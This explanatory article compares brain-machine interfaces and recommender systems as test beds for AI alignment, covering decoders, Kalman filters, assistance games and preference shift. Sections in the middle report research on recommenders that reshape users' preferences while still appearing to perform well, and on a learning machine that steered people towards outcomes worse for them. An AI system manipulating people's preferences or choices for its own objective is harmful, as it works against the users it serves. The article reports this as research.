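# Brain-machine interfaces and recommender systems as test beds for AI that adapts to what people want

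## The two systems and the control loop they share

A brain-machine interface (BMI) turns recorded neural activity into commands for a device, such as a computer cursor, a robotic arm or a program that writes text. Its main medical purpose is to let people with paralysis act and communicate. Many papers call it a brain-computer interface. A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user from a very large number and ranks them. It chooses, for example, the videos on a home page, the next song or the posts in a feed.

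Brain-machine interfaces and recommender systems have little shared history, but both have to estimate what a person wants from indirect evidence, act on that estimate, and keep learning from the person's response. AI assistants face the same task, so both systems interest researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

### From electrodes to a moving cursor

The position of the electrodes largely determines what a BMI can do. Electrodes on the scalp, which record an electroencephalogram (EEG), require no surgery, but the signal weakens as it passes through the skull, the skin, and the fluid and membrane around the brain. In *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control*, Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues (2025) asked 21 able-bodied people to imagine moving single fingers of one hand while a robotic hand moved whichever finger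 the software detected. After a session of practice and retraining, the software picked the right finger out of two in 80.56% of trials (guessing would give about 50%) and out of three in 60.61% (guessing would give about 33%).

Electrodes laid on the surface of the brain record from closer to the source of the signal. *An Electrocorticographic Brain Interface in an Individual with Tetraplegia* reports that a person paralysed in all four limbs learned within a week to steer a cursor in two dimensions using such electrodes. In the last session, the person succeeded in 87% of 176 trials, against a chance rate of 8%. Electrodes inside the brain tissue can pick up single neurons with sub-millisecond timing, but *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* points out that they injure the tissue and cover only a small area.

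*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one man's use of electrodes of this last kind. The participant, T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has left him paralysed and almost unable to speak intelligibly. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Over nearly two years he used the BMI at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job.

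The decoder is the algorithm between the electrodes and the device that maps neural signals to an estimate of the intended action. T15's system runs three decoders. Every 80 milliseconds, the speech decoder computes a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English, and language models then assemble the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The cursor decoder outputs a horizontal and a vertical velocity every 10 milliseconds. A third decoder classifies the signals as "click" or "no click".

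Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2016) name the other parts in *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning*. The effector is whatever the user controls, the task objective is the measure of success, and an update rule adjusts the decoder as data come in. Because nobody can observe a paralysed user's intention directly, they also include an "oracle", a model that supplies the movement the user presumably intended. For a cursor, this movement is usually a straight line towards the target.

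### From a catalogue to a slate

Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives news as an example of where this matters, since readers cannot search for events they have not heard of. Most recommenders work by finding patterns across users ("people who liked this also liked that"), so their estimate of one person's taste depends partly on the choices of many others.

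The usual design is a cascade, which *E2E-GRec* (2025) divides into three stages. Candidate generation cuts billions of items down to a small subset. Ranking scores each remaining item by the response it is likely to get, such as a click or a long viewing time. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for diversity, fairness and revenue. The output is a slate, the short list of items the user sees at one time. At Tencent, the Chinese internet company, the cascade starts from tens to hundreds of millions of items and each stage has tens of milliseconds to finish, according to *TGR* (2026).

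The social network X has published the structure of its ranking stage. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, a model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or linger over a post, and how likely they are to mute, block or report its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, so the weights determine how many likes offset one block: score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … .

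A recommendation can score well on such a measure and still be worthless. *Human-centered recommender systems*, by Konstan and Terveen, retells an example from John Riedl, one of the founders of the field. A printed sign reading "buy bananas and bread" would have a very high success rate in an American supermarket because so many shoppers buy both anyway, so it would help hardly anyone.

Scoring items one by one also ignores how they affect each other. For example, a third cooking video is worth less next to two others. Companies have begun to replace parts of the cascade with single large models. At Yandex Music, one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports 1.41% more active users in the online test. ByteDance's *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) takes candidates scored by an earlier model and builds the slate item by item, so each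 choice depends on the ones before it. It is trained on a score for the complete slate.

### The loop

Underneath these differences both systems repeat the same five steps:

1. The user has an intent or a preference that the system cannot observe.
2. The user produces a signal that depends on it, mixed with noise.
3. The system computes an estimate from the signal.
4. The system acts on the estimate.
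5. The action affects the user, and this alters the next signal.

*Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a calibration task in which T15 looks at a screen with eight circles in a ring and a ninth in the middle. One circle turns green, and he intends to reach it (step 1). He attempts a movement, such as moving a mouse with his right hand, and every 10 milliseconds the computer reduces the resulting neural activity to 512 numbers, two per electrode (step 2). The decoder turns these into a predicted velocity (step 3), and the cursor moves (step 4). T15 sees where it went and adjusts his attempt (step 5). The trial ends when he selects the circle or after 10 seconds, so it can include up to 1,000 passes through the loop.

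In step 5, the user predicts what the device will do as well as correcting its errors. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* describes two monkeys that steered a cursor through a BMI. Visual feedback on the cursor's position took 100 milliseconds to reach the relevant neurons in one animal and 133 in the other, yet their commands fitted the cursor's current position better than the position they had last seen. The animals were predicting the behaviour of the device that was estimating their intent. People also change how they produce the signal. T15 reported that over time he stopped thinking about moving his hand and relied on "intuition" to move the cursor.

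In video recommendation, the loop starts when someone who enjoys woodworking opens YouTube with half an hour to spare (step 1). YouTube says its system uses signals that include the videos this person has watched, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, clicks on "Not interested" and answers to satisfaction surveys (step 2). From these and the habits of similar viewers, the system estimates which videos the person is likely to want (step 3) and fills the home page with them (step 4). The viewer picks one on Japanese joinery, a subject new to them, and watches to the end. This changes their watch history and perhaps their interests (step 5).

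*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this version of the loop. At time t, the user has preferences uₜ, which assign a value to every possible item. The recommender shows a slate sₜ, and the user chooses an item xₜ from it. The user's internal state zₜ, which includes these preferences, then becomes zₜ₊₁. The system can record slates and choices but never records uₜ or zₜ.

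The loops run at very different speeds. A user can correct a drifting cursor within a second, whereas *OneTrans-GSR* is trained partly on whether a customer returns to buy again.

### Policies, rewards and horizons

Decision theory describes steps 3 and 4 in terms of a policy, the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it has observed. The policy is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. In a BMI, the decoder is the policy, as Merel and colleagues note. The situation is the neural activity and cursor position, and the action is the next movement. In a recommender, the policy takes the history of slates and choices and returns the next slate.

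A reward function gives the numerical score that a learning system is trained to maximize. In its general form, R(s, a, s′), the score depends on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. Recommenders commonly use engagement, which is measured use such as clicks, viewing time and replies, as the reward and as a proxy for value.

The simplest learning problem that fits a recommender is the contextual bandit. The system sees a context x, picks an action a, and observes the user's response to it, r(x, a), but not r(x, a′) for any other action a′. If YouTube shows the joinery video and leaves out one on wood carving, it gets no direct evidence about the carving video. In a bandit problem, each decision is also separate, so today's slate doesn't affect who visits tomorrow.

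A Markov decision process (MDP) drops that last simplification. It consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a reward function, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Because an action can now affect later rewards as well as the immediate one, someone has to decide how many steps of reward the system should count. This number is the optimisation horizon H, and the system maximises the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H.

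Suppose one video holds a viewer for five minutes today and leads to one minute of viewing tomorrow, while another holds them for three minutes today and leads to four tomorrow. A myopic system, with H = 1, picks the first. A system with H = 2 picks the second, because it totals seven minutes rather than six. Carroll and colleagues write that recommenders have traditionally been myopic but increasingly optimise for long-term engagement. YouTube names "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of two goals, but we can't infer from this what horizon its software uses.

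### The assistance game

An MDP takes the reward function as given, but with a BMI or a recommender the right reward function is in the user's head. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ stands for what the human values. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching the human. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) uses that name interchangeably with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

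An example from the 2016 paper shows how sharing a reward changes behaviour. A human wants paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips and, ignoring the robot, would make two of them, worth 1.04. A robot that began with all values of θ equally likely and assumed the human was maximising alone would conclude that θ is probably well above one half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.04 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although the reward doesn't explicitly include either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot were absent is not, in general,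 the human's best policy.

The robot therefore cannot interpret an action without a view of how the human chooses actions. Its belief after seeing an action depends on the human's entire policy, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls a distinctive feature of assistance games. For example, the robot should interpret two paperclips differently if the person made them as a demonstration than if the person was simply working.

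The game fits a BMI fairly well. T15 knows which circle he is aiming for, the decoder has to infer it, and they succeed or fail together. The game fits recommenders less well, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the human knows θ, which is doubtful because the woodworker could not have reported a taste for joinery before seeing any. Second, the reward is not purely the user's. *OneTrans-GSR* counts a 2.06% rise in advertiser value among its successes. Fickinger and colleagues extend the game to several people with different interests, but each person may then have reason to mislead the robot about what they want.

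### Intent and preference, misreading and changing

The symbol θ can stand for either an intent or a preference. An intent is what the user is trying to do now, such as reach the green circle or type a particular word. A preference is how the user values possible outcomes. It lasts longer than an intent but may also change.

T15's way of speaking shows the difference between an intent and a preference. In tests, the decoder got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and 96.5% right at about 50 words per minute when he made the movements silently. In daily life he switched to silent speech, which he found took less effort. The decoder estimates the intent behind each sentence, but no decoder in the system estimates his preference for giving up some accuracy for speed and ease. The researchers left that choice to him, just as they gave him on-screen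 controls for cursor speed and click sensitivity.

Recommenders have to account for both what a person is doing at the moment and their lasting tastes. To suggest the next video, YouTube relies mainly on the one now playing, which is evidence of the viewer's current activity. For the home page, it relies primarily on watch history, which is better evidence of lasting tastes. A recommender that confuses the two can show someone plumbing videos for a month because they watched six videos about a dripping tap, even though they have already fixed it.

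When a system misreads a user, its estimate differs from what the user wants, but the user's wants don't change. A system can also change those wants. The assistance game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, can't represent this because θ, which stands for what the user wants, stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow θ to change. Their transition rule, T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), allows the machine's action to affect both the person's next θ and the next state of the world.

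Misreading what a person wants and changing what they want leave different traces in the data. When T15's decoder prints a wrong word, he can see it and compare it with the sentence he meant; he corrected 23,566 sentences through the interface. When a recommender shifts a viewer's tastes, its next predictions may well improve and the viewer may well click more often. As Carroll and colleagues observed in the 2022 paper, a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still appear to perform well as long as the user stayed engaged. Engagement data can therefore reveal that a system has misread a user without showing that it has changed them. Such a change isn't necessarily harmful, since the woodworker may be glad of the joinery and could not have asked for it beforehand.

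## Why researchers study assistance in these two systems

To find out how an AI system should help someone whose wishes it cannot observe, researchers need people who depend on the help and a way to tell whether it worked. Brain-machine interfaces make success easy to measure, but they have few users, and experiments mostly give those users simple goals. Recommender systems have billions of users and affect goals those users care about, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether the recommendations were good.

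### What makes a BMI a useful experiment

BMI users often cannot move a cursor without help because the signal is too weak, whereas a person with a working mouse has little use for help. *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, a Springer Nature press release, describes BMIs as "often inaccurate and unreliable". It summarises a 2025 study of an AI copilot, software that infers what the user is trying to do and helps with the movement. The copilot raised a paralysed participant's performance almost fourfold on tasks such as moving a cursor. It also let the participant use a robotic arm to move coloured blocks to set places, which had been impossible before. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the system is wearable and needs no surgery.

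The experimenter can also decide what the user is trying to do. When T15 aimed at a green circle, the researchers had chosen the circle, so they could count every miss. In *X2T*, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) told participants which word to select with a typing interface, then compared it with the word the interface typed. This advantage is largely limited to the laboratory, because at home no circle marks where T15 wants his cursor to go. Gao and colleagues point out that the tasks used to calibrate a decoder may differ from what people later want to do with it, in which case the decoder receives signals unlike those it learned from.

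The user and the decoder can both learn within one experiment. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which participants wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and tensed their muscles to make a cursor follow a target while the decoder adjusted to them. The signals came from muscles rather than the brain, but the user and decoder adapt to each other as they would in a brain-machine interface. The study grew out of doctoral work, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), which found that one decoder setting changed how much effort participants made without changing how well they performed, an effect that recording only their errors would have missed.

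It is harder to separate what the user learned from what the decoder learned. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) shows that the Washington group's method recovers how the user and decoder behave together but does not, in general, single out one explanation of how the user adapts. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a survey of speech BMIs, also warns that mutual adaptation can destabilise control and obscure what the system is decoding.

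BMIs also let researchers study how people correct a system when correction is difficult. According to *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, a BMI may be the only way a completely paralysed person can control basic parts of daily life. If a brain-controlled wheelchair misreads that person and turns left, they have to object through the same interface that made the mistake. The same difficulty would arise with any AI system that has to interpret the instruction to stop. Gao and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the user can delete a word without using the interface, for example by pressing a button.

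### What recommender systems add

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon made the case for working on recommenders to effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. They argued that better recommenders would be valuable in themselves, but that the main benefit would be progress on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

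They used "aligning" a recommender to mean bringing it closer to what its users value, including what users would choose with more information and more time to think. In one of their examples, a user receives a monthly summary of the time they spent on politics, sport, entertainment and education. The user then says how they would like to divide that time, and the recommender adjusts its recommendations towards that division.

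Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be about a million quality-adjusted life years (years lived in full health) annually. The 1% is a guess, but the number of users helps researchers either way, because they can test a learning method on the behaviour of millions of people instead of in a small simulated world. Users may also have richer goals than reaching a target on a screen, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends. Because recommender systems are already in use, researchers can find out quickly which ideas fail.

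The essay lists five technical problems that recommenders share with AGI:

- Both must withstand manipulation. Intelligence agencies trying to influence elections and companies trying to promote their websites attack recommenders constantly, with far more resources than any internal test team.
- Both would benefit from learning what people value from what they write and say. Language gives a system more information per second than other kinds of human feedback, and people partly acquire their values through stories and moral claims.
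- Careful human judgements are scarce, so both must make good use of a few. In active learning, for example, the system helps choose which cases a person should judge.
- Both must communicate in two directions, explaining their choices and asking users to clarify what they want.
- Designers of both need to know how real people decide, including their biases and how poorly they may understand their own motives. Recommender companies hold the largest records of real decisions and already experiment with ways to combine many people's ratings and votes.

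Part of this list is out of date. People now give chat assistants instructions in ordinary language every day, so researchers no longer need a recommender to study how an AI system learns from such instructions. Recommenders are still valuable for studying attacks, because those by opponents such as intelligence agencies are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### What each can test

A BMI's signal changes even when the user's goal stays the same. Wilson, Stein and colleagues note in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that changes in neural activity build up over time, so BMIs with electrodes in the brain need frequent recalibration. In a recommender, the user's goal can change as well.

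| | Brain-machine interface | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Milliseconds for an action, seconds for a correction, days or longer for drift in the signal | Seconds or minutes for a click, weeks or years for a change in taste |
| Is the goal known? | Yes in a set task, no in everyday use | No; the system infers it from behaviour |
| Number of users | Often one to a few dozen in a study | Up to billions |
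| Whose objective does the system optimise? | Mainly the user's | The company's, which partly overlaps with the user's and may include advertisers' |
| Can the goal itself move? | Rarely during a trial, though the user's way of expressing it can | Yes, and the system may help to move it |

Recommender research lacks a clear way to measure alignment, as a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay illustrates. The commenter, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender, was sure that people preferred its suggestions to random ones but wrote, "I'm not really sure how to go about measuring alignment". The engineer added that few users rate anything, and that what they say they want (uplifting documentaries) differs from what they watch (crime shows). If following users' stated wishes made more of them cancel, it would be unclear whether those wishes or their choices reflected what they really wanted.

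In a BMI task, by contrast, the experimenter knows which circle the user is trying to reach because it is marked in green. Researchers can therefore check whether a method infers intent correctly, and whether it still does so once the user begins to adapt. But they can't use such a task to study users who have not yet worked out what they want, or companies that profit when the system guesses wrong, both of which are common with recommender systems.

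### How the two came together

No single paper seems to have started the study of these two systems together. A forerunner is *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system when a bad trial would harm or annoy someone. SafeOpt assumes that similar settings produce similar results, so it uses the results of settings it has tried to infer which others are probably safe. The researchers tested it on film recommendation and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

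*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) extended the medical use with a successor algorithm that adjusted the stimulation for one patient, paralysed in all four limbs, who was trying to grip. The experiment ran for 10 weeks and 564 trials, and after 300 to 400 of them the physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole range of safe settings. However, these studies paired recommenders with stimulators, which send signals into the nervous system, rather than with devices that decode intent.

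Shared mathematics and shared authors link research on the two systems more closely. In X2T, Gao and colleagues treat typing as a contextual bandit problem, and they cite as a precedent a 2010 paper that used the same approach to recommend news articles. They also cite work on clicks in web search as an earlier case of learning from things people do anyway. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote X2T, also co-wrote the 2016 paper that defined the assistance game and the later Berkeley papers on recommenders and preference shift.

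*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) comes closest to treating the two systems as one problem. It considers machines that influence people's decisions and machines that assist their bodies, and models both as a game between two learners. In the experiments, people used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action h and on a hidden action m, chosen by a machine that was trying to minimise a different quantity.

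In one experiment with 20 people, the machine followed the rule m = L × h. It tried two slightly different values of L in each pair of trials, compared its costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them. After repeated adjustments, people's actions had shifted towards the outcome that was best for the machine and worse for them, even though they still made the best choice its rule allowed. The machine did this without estimating what they wanted. Two other learning rules moved the outcome in people's favour. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced a recommender's possible conflict of interest in a task where they could measure both sides' costs exactly, although they used neither a BMI nor a recommender.

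Other explicit pairings are looser. The editorial *Neural computations for brain machine interface applications* (Kang, Khorasani and colleagues, 2023) describes BMIs as a problem of aligning human and machine values, with two learners in a loop. But its proposed remedy mainly concerns intent. It would give the decoder a model of how people learn and how they expect objects to move, to better infer the user's intended action.

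*Brain-Machine Interfaces & Information Retrieval Challenges and Opportunities* (Moshfeghi and Mcguire, 2025) connects BMIs directly to search and recommendation, where a BMI could serve as an extra sensor. For instance, a search engine could detect a user's uncertainty from an EEG and adjust its results before the user types anything.

### Brain recordings as data for alignment

Some alignment proposals use BMIs as sensors in a similar way, but to train AI systems in general. The reasoning is that text and ratings convey only a little of what a person thinks. A brain recording might add, for example, how amused or uneasy someone felt while reading an answer, and developers could train a model on this richer signal.

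*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarises a two-hour meeting at which sixteen researchers and specialists discussed such ideas. They sorted the ideas into six groups: extracting human knowledge with BMIs, enhancing human abilities, studying how people form values, combining human and AI thinking, emulating whole brains in software, and using brain signals as a reward. In the last group, an AI system might propose an action and use the person's neural response to score it.

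The participants judged that the approaches most likely to help were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. They worried that the hardware would arrive after AGI, or would add more to AI's capabilities than to its safety. These were quick impressions. Participants chose which question to work on, and none chose cost, so the organisers ranked the ideas by cost themselves.

Researchers need only a working interface and a task to use a BMI as a test bed. To use brain recordings as data about values, they would have to find values in the recordings, which is much harder than finding an intended movement. A neural reward could also recreate the main worry about engagement, because a system rewarded for a brain response has an incentive to influence that response, just as a system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to influence what people click.

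Another proposal is to put a general-purpose AI agent inside the BMI. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that agents built on large language models should become active partners of BMI users. The paper appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and presents an argument and guidelines rather than an experiment.

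Some researchers write that present brain-machine interfaces (BMIs) are slow and need long calibration, and that 15–30% of users never gain reliable control. In their proposed system, a person with severe motor impairments would form a broad goal, such as changing something in the room. An AI agent would work out the steps, ask questions, and act once the person approved through a neural signal. During stroke rehabilitation, an agent controlling a robotic exoskeleton would also look for neural signs of fatigue or frustration and adjust the exercise.

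Chen and colleagues consider the objection that language models produce plausible errors, so users would have to check everything the agent produced and correct it through an interface that carries little information. They answer that models are becoming more reliable, that agents can state how confident they are and ask when unsure, and that users' corrections will improve the system. Stated confidence would help because users could focus on doubtful cases. But users would still have to make corrections through the same limited interface that prompted the objection.

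They also propose an "explicit disagreement rate", the percentage of interactions in which the user overrides or challenges the agent. They read a high rate as a sign that users are thinking critically about what the agent does, but the rate could also be high because the agent is bad, or low because the user is too tired to object. A measure of this kind would still be useful, because an agent can complete more tasks while leaving the user with less say. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, report that highly automated systems already reduce users' sense of empowerment, so they offer users three levels of automation.

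### Doubts about the case

Vendrov and Nixon raised several objections to their own proposal. One was that well-behaved recommenders might persuade the public that AI in general is safe. If the methods behind those recommenders stopped working above some level of capability, people would by then have handed over more decisions to machines they could no longer trust. They did not answer this objection and listed it among their main uncertainties.

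They also pointed out that better control can serve any purpose. A company that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it, and a system that understands users' long-term goals can use that understanding to become a bigger part of their lives. Partial success is also risky, because a recommender that filters out anger might filter out justified anger, such as anger at a genocide or at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina, and users might not notice.

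The objection they took most seriously was that the work wasn't neglected, since companies would align their recommenders anyway. They replied that extra research could make this happen sooner. They thought the remaining problems were too hard and risky for companies to fund, but that large investments would follow once someone had shown that an aligned recommender was practical and profitable. Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that demonstration forward by three years. They also thought there was about a 30% chance that this account was badly wrong.

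One commenter disagreed, because recommenders already did what their makers intended, which was to maximise engagement. On this view, the obstacle is politics and coordination, which more research would not remove. Another commenter suggested that dependence on advertising might give companies a reason to keep people on their sites as long as possible. Someone replied to the second commenter that a shortage of research held companies back more than their incentives did. This person argued that companies would adopt a well-tested measure of user value even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth, and pointed to Twitter's request for research on measuring the health of conversations.

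The other comments support both sides. The Netflix engineer did lack a measure. But another reader recalled that Netflix had once aimed at users' film ratings, which had helped this reader find good films. The reader said Netflix later moved to measures that served users less well. If that is right, Netflix had a better measure and gave it up.

The evidence that recommenders cause harm was also weaker than the essay first suggested. The essay had named damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation as side effects. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked its four sources for these claims and disregarded the two that were news articles. Of the two papers, one examined what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the other linked reduced cognitive capacity to phones, not to recommenders in particular. Shah wasn't convinced either way about whether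 there was a major problem. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative".

They maintained that their main argument didn't depend on current systems doing harm, because some changes, such as optimising for what users would endorse on reflection, would do good anyway. Shah doubted that anyone could know this in advance. If a company trained a reward model on thousands of reflective judgements, the model might give a high score to a dangerous post unlike anything in its training data. Or the judgements might come from people who disapprove of mindless fun, which would make the product worse for everyone who enjoys it. He argued that a change made without a specific problem to fix is about as likely to hurt as to help.

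Shah also questioned whether lessons from recommenders would carry over to AGI. He wrote that someone who cares mainly about AGI should work on whatever helps most with AGI, and he expected that to be something other than recommenders. One of the essay's authors answered that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out new sequences of actions towards a goal, and that they constantly meet new situations, unlike systems in the toy environments common in alignment research. Shah replied that most such recommenders are better described as repeating what worked before. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for AGI, but could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%.

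Failures in these systems are probably more informative about stronger AI than successes are. Chasnov and colleagues found that a machine that adjusts one number can steer people against their own interests, and a more capable machine probably can too. But a safeguard that works on the weaker machine may not work on the stronger one. One commenter on the essay concluded that researchers should prefer methods designed to work on more advanced AI as well, even if a simpler method would fix today's recommenders sooner.

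## Inferring intended actions from neural signals

A cursor decoder has to turn noisy measurements of neural activity into movements many times a second. Neurons in the motor cortex tend to fire faster for some directions of movement than for others, but they fire irregularly, so a decoder that relied only on the latest measurement would make the cursor jitter. Many decoders therefore combine the measurements with a prediction of how the movement will continue. A harder problem is that designers need examples of what the user intended to train a decoder, and a paralysed user cannot supply these by moving.

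### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is a standard way to combine a prediction with noisy evidence, and engineers had long used it to track targets and control vehicles. Wu, Black and colleagues (2003), in *Neural Decoding of Cursor Motion using a Kalman Filter*, applied it to 42 neurons in the motor cortex of a monkey that moved a handle to steer a cursor. Every 70 milliseconds they recorded the hand's movement and each neuron's firing rate. Two linear equations describe such data:

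- Movement: xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + wₖ
- Neural activity: zₖ = Hxₖ + qₖ

Here xₖ contains the hand's position, velocity and acceleration at step k, and zₖ contains the firing rates. The matrix A describes how the movement at one step depends on the movement at the previous step, and H describes how each neuron's firing depends on the movement. The terms wₖ and qₖ are random noise, and the matrices W and Q give the size of the noise. Wu and colleagues estimated all four matrices from about three and a half minutes of recordings.

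Once it has these matrices, the decoder repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it applies A to its last estimate, which gives x̂ₖ⁻ = Ax̂ₖ₋₁. It also computes the uncertainty of this prediction, Pₖ⁻ = APₖ₋₁Aᵀ + W. In the correction step, it works out which firing rates the prediction implies, compares them with the rates it has just measured, and adjusts the estimate according to the difference:

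x̂ₖ = x̂ₖ⁻ + Kₖ(zₖ − Hx̂ₖ⁻)

The gain, Kₖ = Pₖ⁻Hᵀ(HPₖ⁻Hᵀ + Q)⁻¹, sets the size of the adjustment. It is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the neural signal is noisy.

Suppose the decoder tracks only horizontal velocity, and the neural signal is scaled so that H = 1. The predicted velocity is 4, with a variance of 4. The neural activity alone gives an estimate of 8, with a variance of 12. The gain is 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, so the new estimate is 4 + 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 5. This is closer to the prediction because the prediction is more reliable. The new variance is (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3, which is lower than that of either source.

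Wu and colleagues used the filter to reconstruct hand movements from recordings. Its mean squared error was 6.28 cm², compared with 8.30 cm² for an earlier linear method that used the last 1.4 seconds of firing. But the monkey was still steering with its hand, so the test could not show how an animal would react to the decoder's mistakes.

The filter also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which the earlier method did not. But it computes this uncertainty, P, from A, H, W and Q, without using the firing rates. If the neurons' behaviour changes after training, the estimates get worse while the variance it gives stays the same.

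### Labels for movements nobody can see

To estimate H, researchers need to know which movement went with which neural activity. They could record the monkey's hand movements, but a paralysed person can't make those movements. Even a healthy animal's arm movements are imperfect examples, because a cursor under neural control responds differently from an arm and the animal may steer it differently.

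Researchers can get the first examples for training a decoder by moving the cursor automatically. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* (Nuyujukian, Albites Sanabria and colleagues, 2018), three people watched a cursor travel to a series of targets and imagined or attempted the hand movements that would have steered it. The software treated the cursor's movement as the intended one, and the participants then improved the decoder by steering with it. Calibration took 4 to 25 minutes a day, after which the participants used email, web browsers and other ordinary applications on an unmodified tablet.

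*A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design* (Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2012) introduced the best-known way of making that improvement, the recalibrated feedback intention-trained Kalman filter (ReFIT). A monkey first steers a cursor with a rough decoder, which often moves the cursor the wrong way. The researchers assume the monkey wanted to move the cursor straight to the target, since it gets a drink for doing so. They therefore turn every decoded velocity towards the target, keeping its speed, and set the velocity to zero whenever the cursor is on the target, because the monkey has to hold the cursor still there for half a second. They then fit a new decoder to the altered velocities.

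For example, suppose the target is directly to the right and the decoder produces the velocity (3, 4), which moves the cursor up and to the right. The speed is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the new label is (5, 0). The neural activity from that moment becomes an example of wanting to move right at speed 5.

In two monkeys, ReFIT halved the time needed to reach a target and settle on it, compared with a standard Kalman filter that decoded velocity. With ReFIT, the animals were 75–85% as fast as with their own arms. Most of the improvement came from stopping on the target, because with the standard filter the cursor first touched the target only a little later but then often overshot and had to come back.

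The ReFIT decoder receives no information about targets after training, which matters because people do not always want to move in straight lines. Although its retraining had assumed straight paths, one monkey steered around barriers with it in 75% of trials, compared with 77% using its arm. The monkey could not do this task with the older decoder. ReFIT also worked when the first decoder was trained on neural signals recorded while a monkey watched a cursor move automatically, with success rates of 94–98% in an easier task.

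Relabelling accounts for only part of ReFIT's improvement, because ReFIT also corrects for how the cursor's position affects neural firing. Evidence from a different kind of decoder suggests that relabelling helps by itself. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates*, two animals used a neural network to control finger movements, and retraining it on their presumed intentions improved performance by 35%. Researchers continue to use the method, for example to decode wrist and finger movements in *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces*.

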